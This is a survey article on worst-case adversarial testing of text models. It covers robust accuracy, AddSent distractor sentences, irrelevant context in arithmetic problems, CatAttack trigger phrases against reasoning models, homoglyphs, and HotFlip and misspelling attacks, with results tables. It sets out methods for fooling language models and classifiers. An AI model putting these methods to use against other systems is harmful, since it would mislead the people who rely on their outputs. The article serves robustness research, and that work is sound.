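# Worst-case adversarial testing of language models, from AddSent to prompt-rewording benchmarks

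## What a worst-case test of a text model measures

A text classifier is a program that reads a passage and assigns it one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "legitimate" for an email. Researchers usually measure its accuracy, the share of examples it labels correctly, on examples that were not in its training data. This shows how well the model does on typical inputs. Worst-case testing adds an adversary, usually another program, that searches for a change to each example that makes the model label it wrongly. The test limits the changes the adversary can make, and all the altered versions of an input that it allows form a perturbation set. An example counts as correct only if the model labels every version in that set correctly.

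*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives three reasons for wanting a worst-case score. First, some systems face people who profit from fooling them. Second, some systems must not fail even rarely, and random testing is bad at exposing rare failures. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a fault that occurs once in a billion. Third, the score has scientific value, because a model that matches people on ordinary examples but does far worse after changes that people barely notice is probably not doing the task the way people do it.

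### Early history

The idea goes back to spam filtering. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues noted that filters which had worked well at first became less effective once spammers began inserting innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. They modelled this as a game in which the spammer loses something for each feature of a message he changes and gains something if the message gets through. He looks for the disguise that passes the filter at the smallest loss, and leaves the message alone if that loss would exceed the gain. The designer then builds a filter that anticipates the disguise. Even for a simple filter that adds up a separate score for each feature, finding the spammer's best disguise is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently, so they used an approximation.

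They also assumed that the spammer knew the filter perfectly. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called that assumption unrealistic and studied how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to evade it.

Interest in the subject grew sharply after 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues made image classifiers mislabel images by changing them too slightly for people to notice. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the connections between the older security work and this later work on deep networks. Tests of text models combine features of both. Their adversary edits words and letters, as the spammer did. The spammer weighed the drawbacks of changes against the gains, but the adversary in a text test usually has a hard limit on how much it may change, as in the image tests.

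### How a text model reads its input

A model computes with numbers, so software first splits the text into tokens, the units that the model handles. In many older models, each token is a whole word, and the software replaces any string outside the model's vocabulary with the same "unknown" placeholder. Other models use word pieces, which the software can combine to form rare or misspelt words. Each token then becomes a word vector, a list of numbers (often 300 in older models). Training gives similar vectors to words used in similar contexts.

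*Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) points out that a word's neighbours in embedding space include its antonyms, such as "slow" for "fast". An adversary that swaps words for their nearest neighbours can therefore reverse a sentence's meaning.

Worst-case tests often target BERT, a language model that Google researchers released in 2018. It learned general patterns of English by predicting hidden words in a large body of text. Developers turn it into a classifier by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of labelled examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative.

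### One review and three misspellings

*Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) gives the example of a short film review, "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness", which a classifier correctly labels positive. Misspelling "beautiful" as "beuatiful" flips the label to negative, and so does shortening "downbeat" to "dwnbeat". Suppose we add a third version, with "trimuph" for "triumph", and the classifier labels it correctly.

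On an ordinary test the review counts as a success, since the model only ever sees the original. Averaged over all four texts, the model is right half the time. In a worst-case test the review is a plain failure, and it would still be one if a single misspelling out of a thousand had fooled the model. Pruthi and colleagues write the score as a formula, which in slightly adapted notation is:

$$R = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\min_{s' \in A(s)} \mathbb{1}[f(s') = y]\right]$$

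Here *s* is a test text, *y* is its correct label, and *A(s)* is its perturbation set. The model *f* gives the label *f(s')* to a member *s'* of that set. The value of 𝟙 is 1 when that label is correct and 0 when it is not, so the minimum over the set is 1 only if the model labels every member correctly. For the three misspellings, the values are 0, 0 and 1, so the minimum is 0. Averaging the minimums over the test texts, written 𝔼, gives the robust accuracy *R*, which is the share of test texts for which the model labels every member of the perturbation set correctly.

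Robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy if the set also contains the unaltered text, as it does in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019). Carlini and colleagues mention another common measure, the average size of the smallest change that causes an error. With this measure, the tester doesn't have to choose a limit in advance but does need a sensible way to measure distance between texts, which is hard to find.

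### Bounds on robust accuracy

Computing *R* exactly means running the model on every member of each perturbation set, or at least until it makes a mistake. This is feasible for small sets, and Pruthi and colleagues did it for single-character edits. For two edits, they kept the most damaging first edit and searched only for a second, accepting that the score might be too high.

The sets of permitted versions quickly grow too large to check in full. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) allowed up to three typing errors per review, with one permitted wrong key for each letter. The review "you've seen them a million times" has 26 letters, which gives 26 versions with one error, 325 with two and 2,600 with three, or 2,951 altogether. The largest set in their test data had 1,436,026 members, and at four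 errors they could no longer check everything. Synonym substitution in long reviews produces sets too large to enumerate. A few hundred random versions give a good estimate of the average, but they may well not include the worst one.

Testers therefore replace the minimum with something they can compute. One option is accuracy under attack, the share of examples the model still gets right after a particular attack, or search for a damaging change. The other is certified accuracy, the share of examples for which testers prove that no member of the set changes the model's correct answer. *CluCERT* (2025), a certification method for language models, expresses its guarantee for each text as a radius, the number of tokens an adversary can replace without changing the model's prediction.

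The two substitutes err in opposite directions. Take any example. If a sound proof covers it, the model is right on every member of the set, so the example also counts towards robust accuracy. And if the model is right on every member, no search confined to the set can find an error, so the example also survives the attack. Hence, for the same model, examples and perturbation set:

**certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack**

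A proof can fail on an example that is robust, because the mathematics behind it is too imprecise, and a search can miss an error that exists. Huang and colleagues show how many errors a search can miss by running both an attack and a check of every altered version on short film reviews. The figures below are percentages, with up to three changes allowed per review. "Adversarial training" means that the model also trained on altered examples found by the attack.

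| Changes and training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors, normal training | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| Typing errors, adversarial training | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 |
| Synonyms, normal training | 84.8 | 71.3 | 69.8 |

After adversarial training, about three reviews in four still had a version with typing errors that the model got wrong, although the problem looked nearly solved when judged by the attack alone. For example, the attack missed that changing "seen" to "sern" flipped the label of a review containing the phrase "a million times". For synonyms, where the largest set had only 5,136 members, the attack's estimate was within two percentage points of the true worst-case accuracy.

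A weak search makes a model look more robust than it is. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) compared two searches for synonym substitutions against one sentiment classifier. The attack success rate, the share of originally correct examples on which the attack finds a change that makes the model wrong, was 52% for a greedy search, which makes one promising substitution after another. It was 97% for a genetic search, which keeps a population of altered reviews and recombines the best of them. The classifier's ordinary accuracy was 90%, so its accuracy under attack comes to roughly 43% with the greedy search and under 3% with the genetic search.

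When an attack and a proof are both available, worst-case accuracy lies between the accuracy under attack and the accuracy the proof certifies. Jia and colleagues report 75.0% accuracy under attack and 74.2% certified accuracy for a classifier they trained to resist synonym substitution, so its worst-case accuracy is known to within one percentage point. For the same type of classifier with standard training, the figures were 7.9% and 0.1%. The 7.9% shows that this classifier is not robust, while the 0.1% could result from a loose proof.

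Successful and failed attacks should therefore be treated differently. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) recommends taking a successful paraphrase attack as direct evidence of vulnerability, and reporting a failed one only together with the search procedure used. Published usage is often looser. For example, *AdaptDel* (2025) uses "robust accuracy" for the share of examples on which a given attack failed or ran out of time. This is accuracy under that attack, and counting timeouts makes it a generous measure.

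### The choices behind a score

Roth and colleagues break an attack on text into a goal, a set of permitted transformations, a search method and constraints on the result. The goal is usually to make the model give any wrong label. The choices that matter for interpreting a score are which changes to the text were allowed, how the attack searched among them, what access the adversary had to the model, and how the test checked that the original label was still correct for the changed text.

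The perturbation set defines the quantity that a worst-case test estimates. Robust accuracy against misspellings and robust accuracy against synonyms are separate properties of a model, and neither puts a limit on the other. The attack's search method and its access to the model affect only how close the estimate comes to the true robust accuracy.

With white-box access the adversary sees the model's parameters and its gradients, which indicate how the model's error would respond to a small change in each input number. One calculation then ranks every candidate edit, though only approximately. With black-box access the adversary sees only outputs and must try its edits one at a time, which is slower but measures their effect directly. Carlini and colleagues argue for testing with full access, because robustness against an adversary who knows everything implies robustness against one who knows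 less, and the converse does not hold. (A threat model is the full statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted actions.)

The remaining choice concerns validity, which means that people would still give the altered example the label that the test treats as correct. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, treat validity as necessary for an adversarial score to be meaningful. If an edit turns a favourable review into an unfavourable one, a model that changes its answer is right, but the test marks it wrong. Invalid examples therefore lower the score, while a weak search raises it, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

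### Why text is harder than images

Validity is easy to preserve in image tests, because an adversary can shift thousands of pixels by amounts too small to see, and a picture of a dog remains a picture of a dog. Alzantot and colleagues stress that in text every changed word is visible, and a single one can reverse the meaning. Words are also discrete. A slightly altered word vector generally corresponds to no word, so the gradient methods that work on images do not carry over directly.

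A small change in wording can change a sentence's meaning. Jia and Liang give the example of a sentence about Tesla moving to Chicago in 1880 and a nearly identical one about Tadakatsu moving there in 1881. A model can therefore fail in two opposite ways. Oversensitivity is changing the answer when the meaning has not changed, and the image tests exploit it. Overstability is failing to notice that a small change has altered the meaning. Jia and Liang's test, AddSent, exploits overstability by adding a misleading sentence to a passage.

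Edits to text are visible, with one exception. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) uses a technique from Boucher and colleagues that replaces letters with look-alike characters, called homoglyphs, and inserts invisible characters. The text looks the same on the screen, but the software splits it into wrong or unknown tokens. According to *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026), the most popular large language models now recognise many homoglyphs, but most of them fail on at least one look-alike for the digit 7 that people read easily.

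### The worst of several tries

Taking the minimum over several versions of a text lowers scores even when no version is harder than the others, because each added version is another chance for a random error. Suppose a careful reader errs 5% of the time, at random and independently on each text. If she reads five equally hard versions of every passage, and a passage counts as correct only when she gets all five right, her score is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. With twenty versions it would be about 36%.

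Jia and Liang saw this effect when they tested people on their altered passages. Human scores fell from 92.6 to 79.5 under AddSent, which counts the worst result from up to five versions per question. When people instead saw one version chosen at random, they scored 89.2. Most of the apparent damage came from the counting rule, so Jia and Liang treat 89.2 as the more meaningful figure. If people's mistakes were independent across five versions, the worst-case score would have fallen further, to about 68, treating the score as a simple success rate even though it gives partial credit. The actual fall was smaller, presumably because people's mistakes cluster on the difficult questions and some questions had fewer than five versions.

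A classifier that always returns the same label for the same text makes no random slips of this kind. Many language models, however, choose their words partly at random, so their scores can fall by chance, as the reader's does. A sensible control is to run such a model on the unaltered text as many times as the adversary had versions to try, and to use the worst of those runs as the baseline.

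## AddSent: adding a misleading sentence to a passage

AddSent tests reading comprehension, the task of answering questions about a passage. Jia and Liang built it from the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), a collection of 107,785 questions that people wrote about paragraphs from Wikipedia. The model has to answer each question by picking out a span of one or more consecutive words from the paragraph.

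SQuAD's main measure, the F1 score, gives partial credit. Precision is the share of words in the model's answer that belong to the correct answer, and recall is the share of words in the correct answer that the model included. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If the correct answer is "John Elway" and the model answers "Elway", precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.67. An answer with no correct words scores 0. The overall score is the average F1 across all questions, multiplied by 100. The best system in 2017 scored 84.7 and people scored 91.2, so machines seemed to read almost as well as people.

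Jia and Liang suspected that the models were mostly picking a phrase of the right type near words from the question. One of their passages mentions that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38. Asked which quarterback was 38 in that game, BiDAF, a strong model of the time, correctly answered "John Elway". Jia and Liang then added a sentence to the end of the passage: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." The model changed its answer to "Jeff Dean", although the new sentence is about a different man, number and event.

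Jia and Liang decided against paraphrasing the passage, the closest equivalent of the image tests, because most edits to a sentence change its meaning and programs could not yet paraphrase reliably. They added a sentence instead, which leaves the original answer correct as long as the new sentence does not contradict it. This tests for overstability, whereas paraphrasing would test for oversensitivity. They put the new sentence last because one in the middle could separate a pronoun from its noun, and readers expect the first sentence to introduce the topic.

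### How AddSent writes the sentence

Jia and Liang illustrate the procedure with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. The program changes the question so that it asks about something else. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database, and replaces names and numbers with a nearby word in embedding space. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". If the program finds nothing to change, it leaves the example as it was.
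2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one. Jia and Liang defined 26 types and chose one fake answer for each, so any person's name becomes "Jeff Dean". The real answer here is a proper noun that the software could not classify further, and the fake answer for that type is "Central Park".
3. About 50 hand-written grammar rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
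4. Five crowdworkers separately correct the statement's English. Three others then throw out any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the correct answer, which leaves at most five sentences.

AddSent runs the model once with each approved sentence and keeps the worst result. The perturbation set has at most five members and the adversary tries them all, so the score is the exact worst case over that set, measured in F1 rather than as right or wrong. Sentences outside the set could lower the score further.

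### Variants with more and less access

AddSent needs only the model's answers to a handful of queries. AddOneSent adds one of the approved sentences at random, so it needs no access to the model.

AddAny adds ten words that need not form a sentence. It starts with ten random common words and goes through the positions in random order. At each position, it tries 20 random common words and every word of the question, and keeps the one that most lowers the model's expected F1 score. Calculating this score requires the probability that the model assigns to each possible answer. AddAny uses the expected score because most word changes leave the model's top answer the same. The search stops when the top answer scores zero, and if three passes fail, it adds four new starting points. This can take thousands of queries per question. AddCommon works the same way but doesn't try the question's words.

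Jia and Liang ran all four adversaries against two models, BiDAF and Match-LSTM, on 1,000 SQuAD questions. They tested each as a single model and as an ensemble, which combines several trained copies. The last column averages the four models' results.

| Adversary | What it adds | Access to the model | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | None | 75.6 |
| AddCommon | Ten common words | Answer probabilities, up to thousands of queries | 46.1 |
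| AddOneSent | One approved sentence at random | None | 43.4 |
| AddSent | The worst of up to five approved sentences | Answers to up to five queries | 31.3 |
| AddAny | Ten words, common or from the question | Answer probabilities, up to thousands of queries | 6.7 |

AddAny can choose from at least 10³⁰ word sequences, and its search covers only a tiny fraction of them, so the true worst-case score is 6.7 or lower. Allowing the question's own words lowers the score from 46.1 with AddCommon to 6.7 with AddAny.

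AddAny has no step that checks validity. Jia and Liang examined 100 of its successes by hand and found none that contradicted the correct answer, but they did not test people on its gibberish. They also examined 100 of AddSent's successes and found one contradiction, where the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic" and so barely changed the question. Seven others had small grammatical errors, as in "The Alaskan Archipelago are made up almost entirely of hamsters."

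### The harm from any distractor and from the worst one

Jia and Liang also ran AddSent on twelve published models that they had not used while developing it. Across all sixteen models, the mean F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4, and no model scored above 46.6. The mean F1 on the same models under AddOneSent was also 46.6, so the loss can be divided into the 28.8 points lost under AddOneSent and a further 10.2 points lost under AddSent.

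| | Unaltered | AddOneSent | AddSent | Lost to a random sentence | Further loss to the worst sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen models | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 10.2 |
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 | 3.4 | 9.7 |

Having any distractor at all accounts for about three quarters of the models' loss and about a quarter of people's. Most of the rest of people's loss comes from counting the worst of several attempts. The last column is almost the same for both, but their errors differ. When the models went from a right answer to a wrong one under AddSent, they picked a span in the added sentence 96.6% of the time. People did so in only 27.3% of such cases, so most of their errors were ordinary mistakes.

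The models lose over 25 points more than people do even when the added sentence is chosen at random, without access to the model or selection of the worst result.

### Why the models failed

The pattern of failures is consistent with the models matching words. They did better when the question repeated a phrase from the passage. Among the questions that the BiDAF ensemble still got right under AddSent, 41.5% shared four consecutive words with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of those it got wrong. The models also did better on short questions. AddSent often changes only a word or two, so a distractor shares most of its words with a long question but may share hardly any with a short one.

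Some distractors worked even though they barely made sense as answers. For the question "How does Kenya curb corruption?", the added sentence was "Tanzania is curbing corruption", and the model answered "corruption".

AddSent examples transfer well between models. The BiDAF ensemble scored 34.2 on sentences chosen to fool it, 39.1 on sentences chosen to fool the single Match-LSTM model, and 46.9 on sentences chosen at random. A sentence that misleads one model is more likely than average to mislead another, which suggests a shared weakness. AddAny's word sequences transfer less well. Sequences built against the single Match-LSTM model cut that model's score to 7.6 but left the BiDAF ensemble at 60.9. Much of AddAny's extra damage seems to come from peculiarities of the model it targets.

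### Training on one adversary

An obvious remedy is to train the model on examples like these. Jia and Liang ran the first three steps of AddSent on the SQuAD training questions, skipping the costly crowdwork, and trained BiDAF on both the original and altered examples. Its score under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4, while its score on ordinary questions fell by less than a point.

AddSentMod makes two small changes to AddSent. It puts the distractor at the start of the passage and uses different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean". The retrained model scored 39.2 on this version, against 34.3 for a model without the extra training. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence of the passage and reject the usual fake answers, which is enough to pass AddSent but has little to do with understanding the question.

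In *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, Wang and Bansal (2018) removed both shortcuts from the training data. Their method, AddSentDiverse, puts the distractor at a random place in the passage and draws the fake answer from all SQuAD training answers of the same type. They trained a stronger version of BiDAF on data in which 20% of the examples were altered. The table gives F1 scores. AddSentPrepend is AddSent with the distractor at the start of the passage.

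| Training data | Ordinary SQuAD | AddSent | AddSentPrepend | AddSentMod |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 41.96 |
| With AddSent examples | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 46.85 |
| With AddSentDiverse examples | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 77.06 |

The middle row shows that the distractor's position mattered more as a shortcut than the fake answers did. Moving the distractor to the front lowers the AddSent-trained model's score by almost 28 points, and changing the fake answers as well lowers it by another five. With varied training, the model scores about the same wherever the distractor is placed.

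The remaining gap to ordinary SQuAD is about 6.5 points. Wang and Bansal narrowed it slightly by marking which words in the passage have a synonym or antonym in the question. These marks raised the score under AddSent to 78.91, but they helped little without the adversarial training, presumably because antonyms are rarely useful for answering ordinary SQuAD questions. Of the remaining errors, 63.7% were on questions that the model also got wrong without a distractor.

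All of these test sets come from the same sentence generator, though, and AddSentDiverse varies the same two features that AddSentMod changes. The results show that the model no longer relies on those two shortcuts, but not how it would do against a different kind of distractor, such as AddAny's.

A defence may also fix one fault but neglect the opposite one. In *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization*, Zhou, Huang and Zhu (2019) give the example of a question about the largest city in America in the 1790s. The answer should change if "Canada" replaces "America", but not if "the nineties of the 18th century" replaces "1790s". They argue that earlier defences dealt with only one of these cases, and that adversarial training does not help with patterns missing from the training data. Their method uses dictionaries of related words to lower the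 probability of answers from sentences whose names or dates conflict with the question.

### Irrelevant sentences in arithmetic problems

Large language models write out an answer instead of selecting a span, but testers can distract them in much the same way. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, took 100 school arithmetic problems and inserted one irrelevant sentence before the question. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the task is to find Jessica's current age. The added sentence gives the age of Claire's father twenty years ago, which doesn't change the answer of 24.

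The researchers generated the sentences from templates that varied the topic, the names and the size of the numbers, and checked by hand that none affected the answer. They tested models on 4,000 of the resulting 58,052 altered problems, about 40 for each original.

They report micro accuracy, the average over all altered problems, and macro accuracy, the share of original problems that the model solves with every one of the tested sentences. Macro accuracy is therefore the robust accuracy for the sample of about 40 sentences per problem, and an upper bound on robust accuracy for the full set of about 580. The figures below are percentages for code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family.

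| Prompting method | Original problems | Micro accuracy | Macro accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 95.0 | 72.4 | 6.0 |
| Chain of thought, majority of 20 answers | 96.0 | 88.1 | 30.0 |
| Least-to-most, majority of 20 answers | 99.0 | 93.4 | 45.0 |

Chain-of-thought prompting shows the model a worked example with its steps, and least-to-most prompting has it split the problem into smaller ones first. In the last row, at least one of the tested sentences led to a wrong answer on more than half the problems, although distractors appear to have little effect on the model when judged by the average.

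Telling the model to feel free to ignore irrelevant information raised the accuracy of plain chain-of-thought prompting from 72.4% to 77.8% on average, and from 6.0% to 15.0% in the worst case. Sentences that resembled the problem were again the most harmful. Accuracy was 63.1% with sentences on the same topic and 80.7% with sentences on a different one. Shi and colleagues also cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information made children, and even some adults, worse at solving problems, so people may not be able to ignore it completely either.

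### Trigger sentences for reasoning models

AddAny needs a new search for every question. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) describes a search for a single piece of text that works on many questions. On SQuAD, these triggers had a success rate of nearly 50% against BiDAF for questions beginning with "who", "when" or "where". They also had some effect on three other models that were not used in the search.

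Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, applied the idea to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Querying a reasoning model thousands of times is slow and expensive, so the paper's method, CatAttack, uses a cheaper surrogate, DeepSeek V3, to search for text that causes errors. One language model adds text before or after a maths problem and revises it if the problem's meaning seems to have changed. The surrogate then answers, and a third model compares its answer with the correct one. The cycle repeats up to 20 times.

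The search succeeded on 574 of the 1,618 problems that the surrogate had originally solved, or 35%. Of those 574 altered problems, 114 also produced a wrong answer from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. When the researchers checked the successful ones by hand, only 60% still had their original meaning, and R1's answer was actually wrong in about 80% of those, so roughly half of the apparent successes were valid. AddSent, which used a human filter, had one invalid example in a hundred.

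They extracted three sentences from the successes to attach to any problem. These were a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings, and a question about whether the answer could be around 175. On 225 new problems, R1's error rate was 1.5% without a trigger, and at least one of the three triggers produced an error on 4.5% of the problems. For a smaller model trained on R1's outputs, the combined rate was 8.0%, about 2.8 times its baseline.

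The widely quoted threefold increase is weaker evidence than it looks. If 1.5% is the error rate for a single run, three independent runs with no trigger would produce at least one error about 4.4% of the time, so chance could explain nearly all of the rise. The results for single triggers don't have this problem, and for R1 they were 1.7, 1.0 and 2.0 times the baseline. If those figures follow the order in which the paper lists the triggers, the sentence about cats made no difference to R1, although the abstract says it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. With 225 problems, an error rate of 1.5% is also only three or four wrong answers.

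The savings advice also raises a question of validity. In the paper's example, Kim spends $25,000 to open a shop, has expenses of $1,500 a month and recovers her costs in ten months. The correct answer for her monthly revenue is $4,000, but with the advice attached the model answered $4,625, which is what she would need if she had to set aside 20% of her profit each month. The model had treated the advice as a condition of the problem, and some human readers might do the same.

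There is firmer evidence that triggers make responses longer. With a trigger attached, 28.0% of R1's responses and 26.4% of those from OpenAI's o1 grew to more than one and a half times their original length. An attacker could therefore make a model slower and more expensive to run even when its answers stay correct.

### Results from 2026

Recent models vary widely in how well they cope with irrelevant text, and how closely that text resembles the question still matters a great deal. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added three kinds of distractor to eleven existing benchmarks. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro averaged 77.8 without distractors, 70.8 with a random document, 62.5 with an unrelated chat history and 48.0 with text that a language model had written to resemble the question. This look-alike text lowered the model's score from 84.0 to 33.0 on one set of questions that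 require combining several documents, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics.

Logic puzzles allow a cleaner comparison because testers can add rules that don't affect the conclusion. In *QMFOL* (2026), as the number of such rules rose to 20, scores fell less for Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort than for most other models. For the least robust model, Qwen3-32B, 600 tokens of meaningless filler had very little effect, so the content of the rules caused the harm, not the extra length. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) kept the required reasoning at four steps and found that most of its freely downloadable models were stable with 32 irrelevant rules. At least three still had perfect scores with 128, whereas a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 fell to 65% with 64.

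Results are worse in some other settings, such as maths problems in Bangla. *DAGGER* (2026) found that distractors lowered reasoning models' accuracy on these problems by 14 to 20 percentage points, even though the models used about five times as many tokens as standard models. The most harmful distractors gave quantities for people or things related to the subject of the problem.

Training models to resist distractors has had mixed results. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that training on strong distractors in arithmetic also helped with problems unlike those in the training data, whereas AddSent training had not. Lee and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning lowered a small Qwen model's score on look-alike distractors from 24.6 to 16.7. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, raised the score to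 31.5 when the reward depended only on the final answer, and to 33.4 when it also depended on identifying the helpful information.

All the figures for 2026 so far are averages, and averages can hide changes on single questions. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of random pseudo-words in front of benchmark questions. They used ten such texts and ran each question 20 times with them and 20 times without. For each model, they took the tenth of questions on which accuracy fell most and subtracted the fall that random variation alone would produce. The table gives the results in percentage points for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, with reasoning switched off.

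| Model | Change in overall accuracy | Fall on the worst-affected tenth |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | +0.3 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 15.9 |
| gpt-5.4 | −2.1 | 26.2 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | −3.6 | 47.3 |

Overall accuracy barely moves because the pseudo-words help on some questions and hurt on others. This is oversensitivity, since random letters cannot be mistaken for an answer, and AddSent was designed to expose the opposite problem. The figures also average over the ten texts, so a score that counted only the worst text for each question would be lower. Zhang and colleagues mention that Wang and colleagues did search for distractions, using an automated tree search, and found that these strongly reduced performance.

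Letting gpt-5.4 reason first, even at low effort, sharply reduced the fall on the worst-affected questions. Going from medium to high effort brought no further gain, and the fall on some questions remained large. But Lee and colleagues found that accuracy fell as reasoning grew longer in the presence of distractors. The two findings may be compatible, because look-alike text, unlike pseudo-words, gives the model something plausible to reason about. Harder questions may also cause both longer reasoning and more errors.

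Zhang and colleagues found almost no overlap between models in which questions the pseudo-words affected. On MMLU-Pro, the changes in accuracy on individual questions had an average correlation of 0.00 between models. Jia and Liang's sentences transferred because the models of 2017 all tended to match words, but knowing which questions pseudo-words cause one current model to fail would be of little use for predicting the failures of another.

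## Misspellings chosen to defeat word recognition

Unlike AddSent, which leaves every word of the original passage in place, a misspelling attack changes words by a letter or two. Assuming readers can still understand the text, the attack tests a model for oversensitivity. Even a short text has thousands of possible edits, so the adversary needs a way to choose among them.

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018), in *HotFlip*, chose edits with the model's gradients, which requires white-box access. Their target model read news stories letter by letter and sorted them into world news, sport, business, and science and technology. Each letter entered the model as a list of zeros with a single 1 in the place that stands for that letter. Changing letter *a* to letter *b* moves the 1, so one number falls by 1 and another rises by 1. The gradient shows how fast the model's error, *J*, would rise with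 each of these numbers. For the *j*-th letter of the *i*-th word, the estimated effect of the change is therefore:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{ij}^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{ij}^{(a)}}$$

The adversary can compute all of these estimates with one forward and one backward pass through the model. Trying every single-character replacement in a 200-character text, with an alphabet of 70, would take 13,800 runs. The estimates are rough because a gradient describes very small changes, and replacing a letter is a large one. To edit several letters, the adversary uses a beam search, which keeps the ten most promising altered texts at each step and makes a further change to each. A greedy search was less effective.

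In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" in a story about the centenary of Soweto changed the model's label from "world", with 57% confidence, to "science and technology", with 95%. The adversary could change up to a tenth of the characters in a text but could not turn a word into another word in the vocabulary, because that would be more likely to alter the meaning. It succeeded on more than 90% of texts even when Ebrahimi and colleagues counted only mistakes that the model made with at least 90% confidence. When they lowered that threshold to 50%, the adversary changed about one character in 24 on average. Crowdworkers labelled the altered stories almost as accurately as the originals, with a median accuracy of 85.7% compared with 87.5%.

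Changing so few letters may have been enough because a model that reads letters produces a word vector for any string, even one that is not a word. When "local" was changed to "loral", the words with the closest vectors were "moral" and "coral", and "local" was not among the closest five.

Training on examples from the gradient method cut the attack success rate from 98.2% to 69.3%, while training on random letter changes cut it only to 95.6%. The rate remained as high as 69.3% partly because the attack used in training was weaker than the one used in testing. To save time, the training attack made all its changes at once from a single gradient, while the test attack used the full beam search.

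### Four edits to the inside of a word

Pruthi and colleagues chose a smaller set of edits and searched it more thoroughly, using only the model's outputs. Their adversary can swap two adjacent letters, drop a letter, add a letter, or replace a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. It can change only the internal letters of words with at least four letters, and it skips stopwords (very common words such as "with"). These limits come from studies of reading, which found that people understand text with jumbled internal letters if the first and last letters stay in place.

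The number of options differs greatly between the four edits. "Beautiful" has seven internal letters, which give six adjacent pairs to swap and seven letters to drop. TextAttack, a software library of attacks on text models, uses a keyboard map in which "f" has seven neighbours and each of the other internal letters has five, which makes 37 replacements. Any of 26 letters can be inserted into any of eight gaps, which makes 208 insertions. Seven of these are duplicates, because doubling an internal letter gives the same spelling whether the new letter goes before or after the original, so 201 remain. Together, the four edits produce 251 misspellings.

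| Edit | Example | Versions of "beautiful" | BERT's accuracy after one edit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | beautiful | 1 | 90.3 |
| Swap | beuatiful | 6 | 64.1 |
| Drop | beautful | 7 | 59.2 |
| Keyboard | beautigul | 37 | 54.3 |
| Add | beauwtiful | 201 | 46.2 |
| Any of the four | | 251 | 45.8 |

BERT's accuracy in labeling film reviews as positive or negative falls as the attacker's options increase. With two edits of any kind, accuracy drops to 24.6%, well below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing.

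Pruthi and colleagues found that BERT copes worse with misspellings than a model with a fixed list of whole words, even though BERT can still use the undamaged pieces of a misspelt word. The word-only model maps nearly all 251 misspellings to the same "unknown" placeholder, so the attacker can remove "beautiful" but has little control over what replaces it, except where an edit produces another word in the vocabulary. A word-piece model splits each misspelling into different pieces, and a character model receives each as a different sequence, so the attacker can try some 250 separate inputs and keep the most damaging one.

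Their comparison of two recurrent networks, models that read a text in sequence, supports this explanation. One edit lowered the word-only model's accuracy from 79.2% to 58.6% and the character-only model's from 70.3% to 32.6%. The word-only model's accuracy also varied much less with the type of edit, ranging from 60.0% to 64.3% across all four types, compared with 46.2% to 64.1% for BERT.

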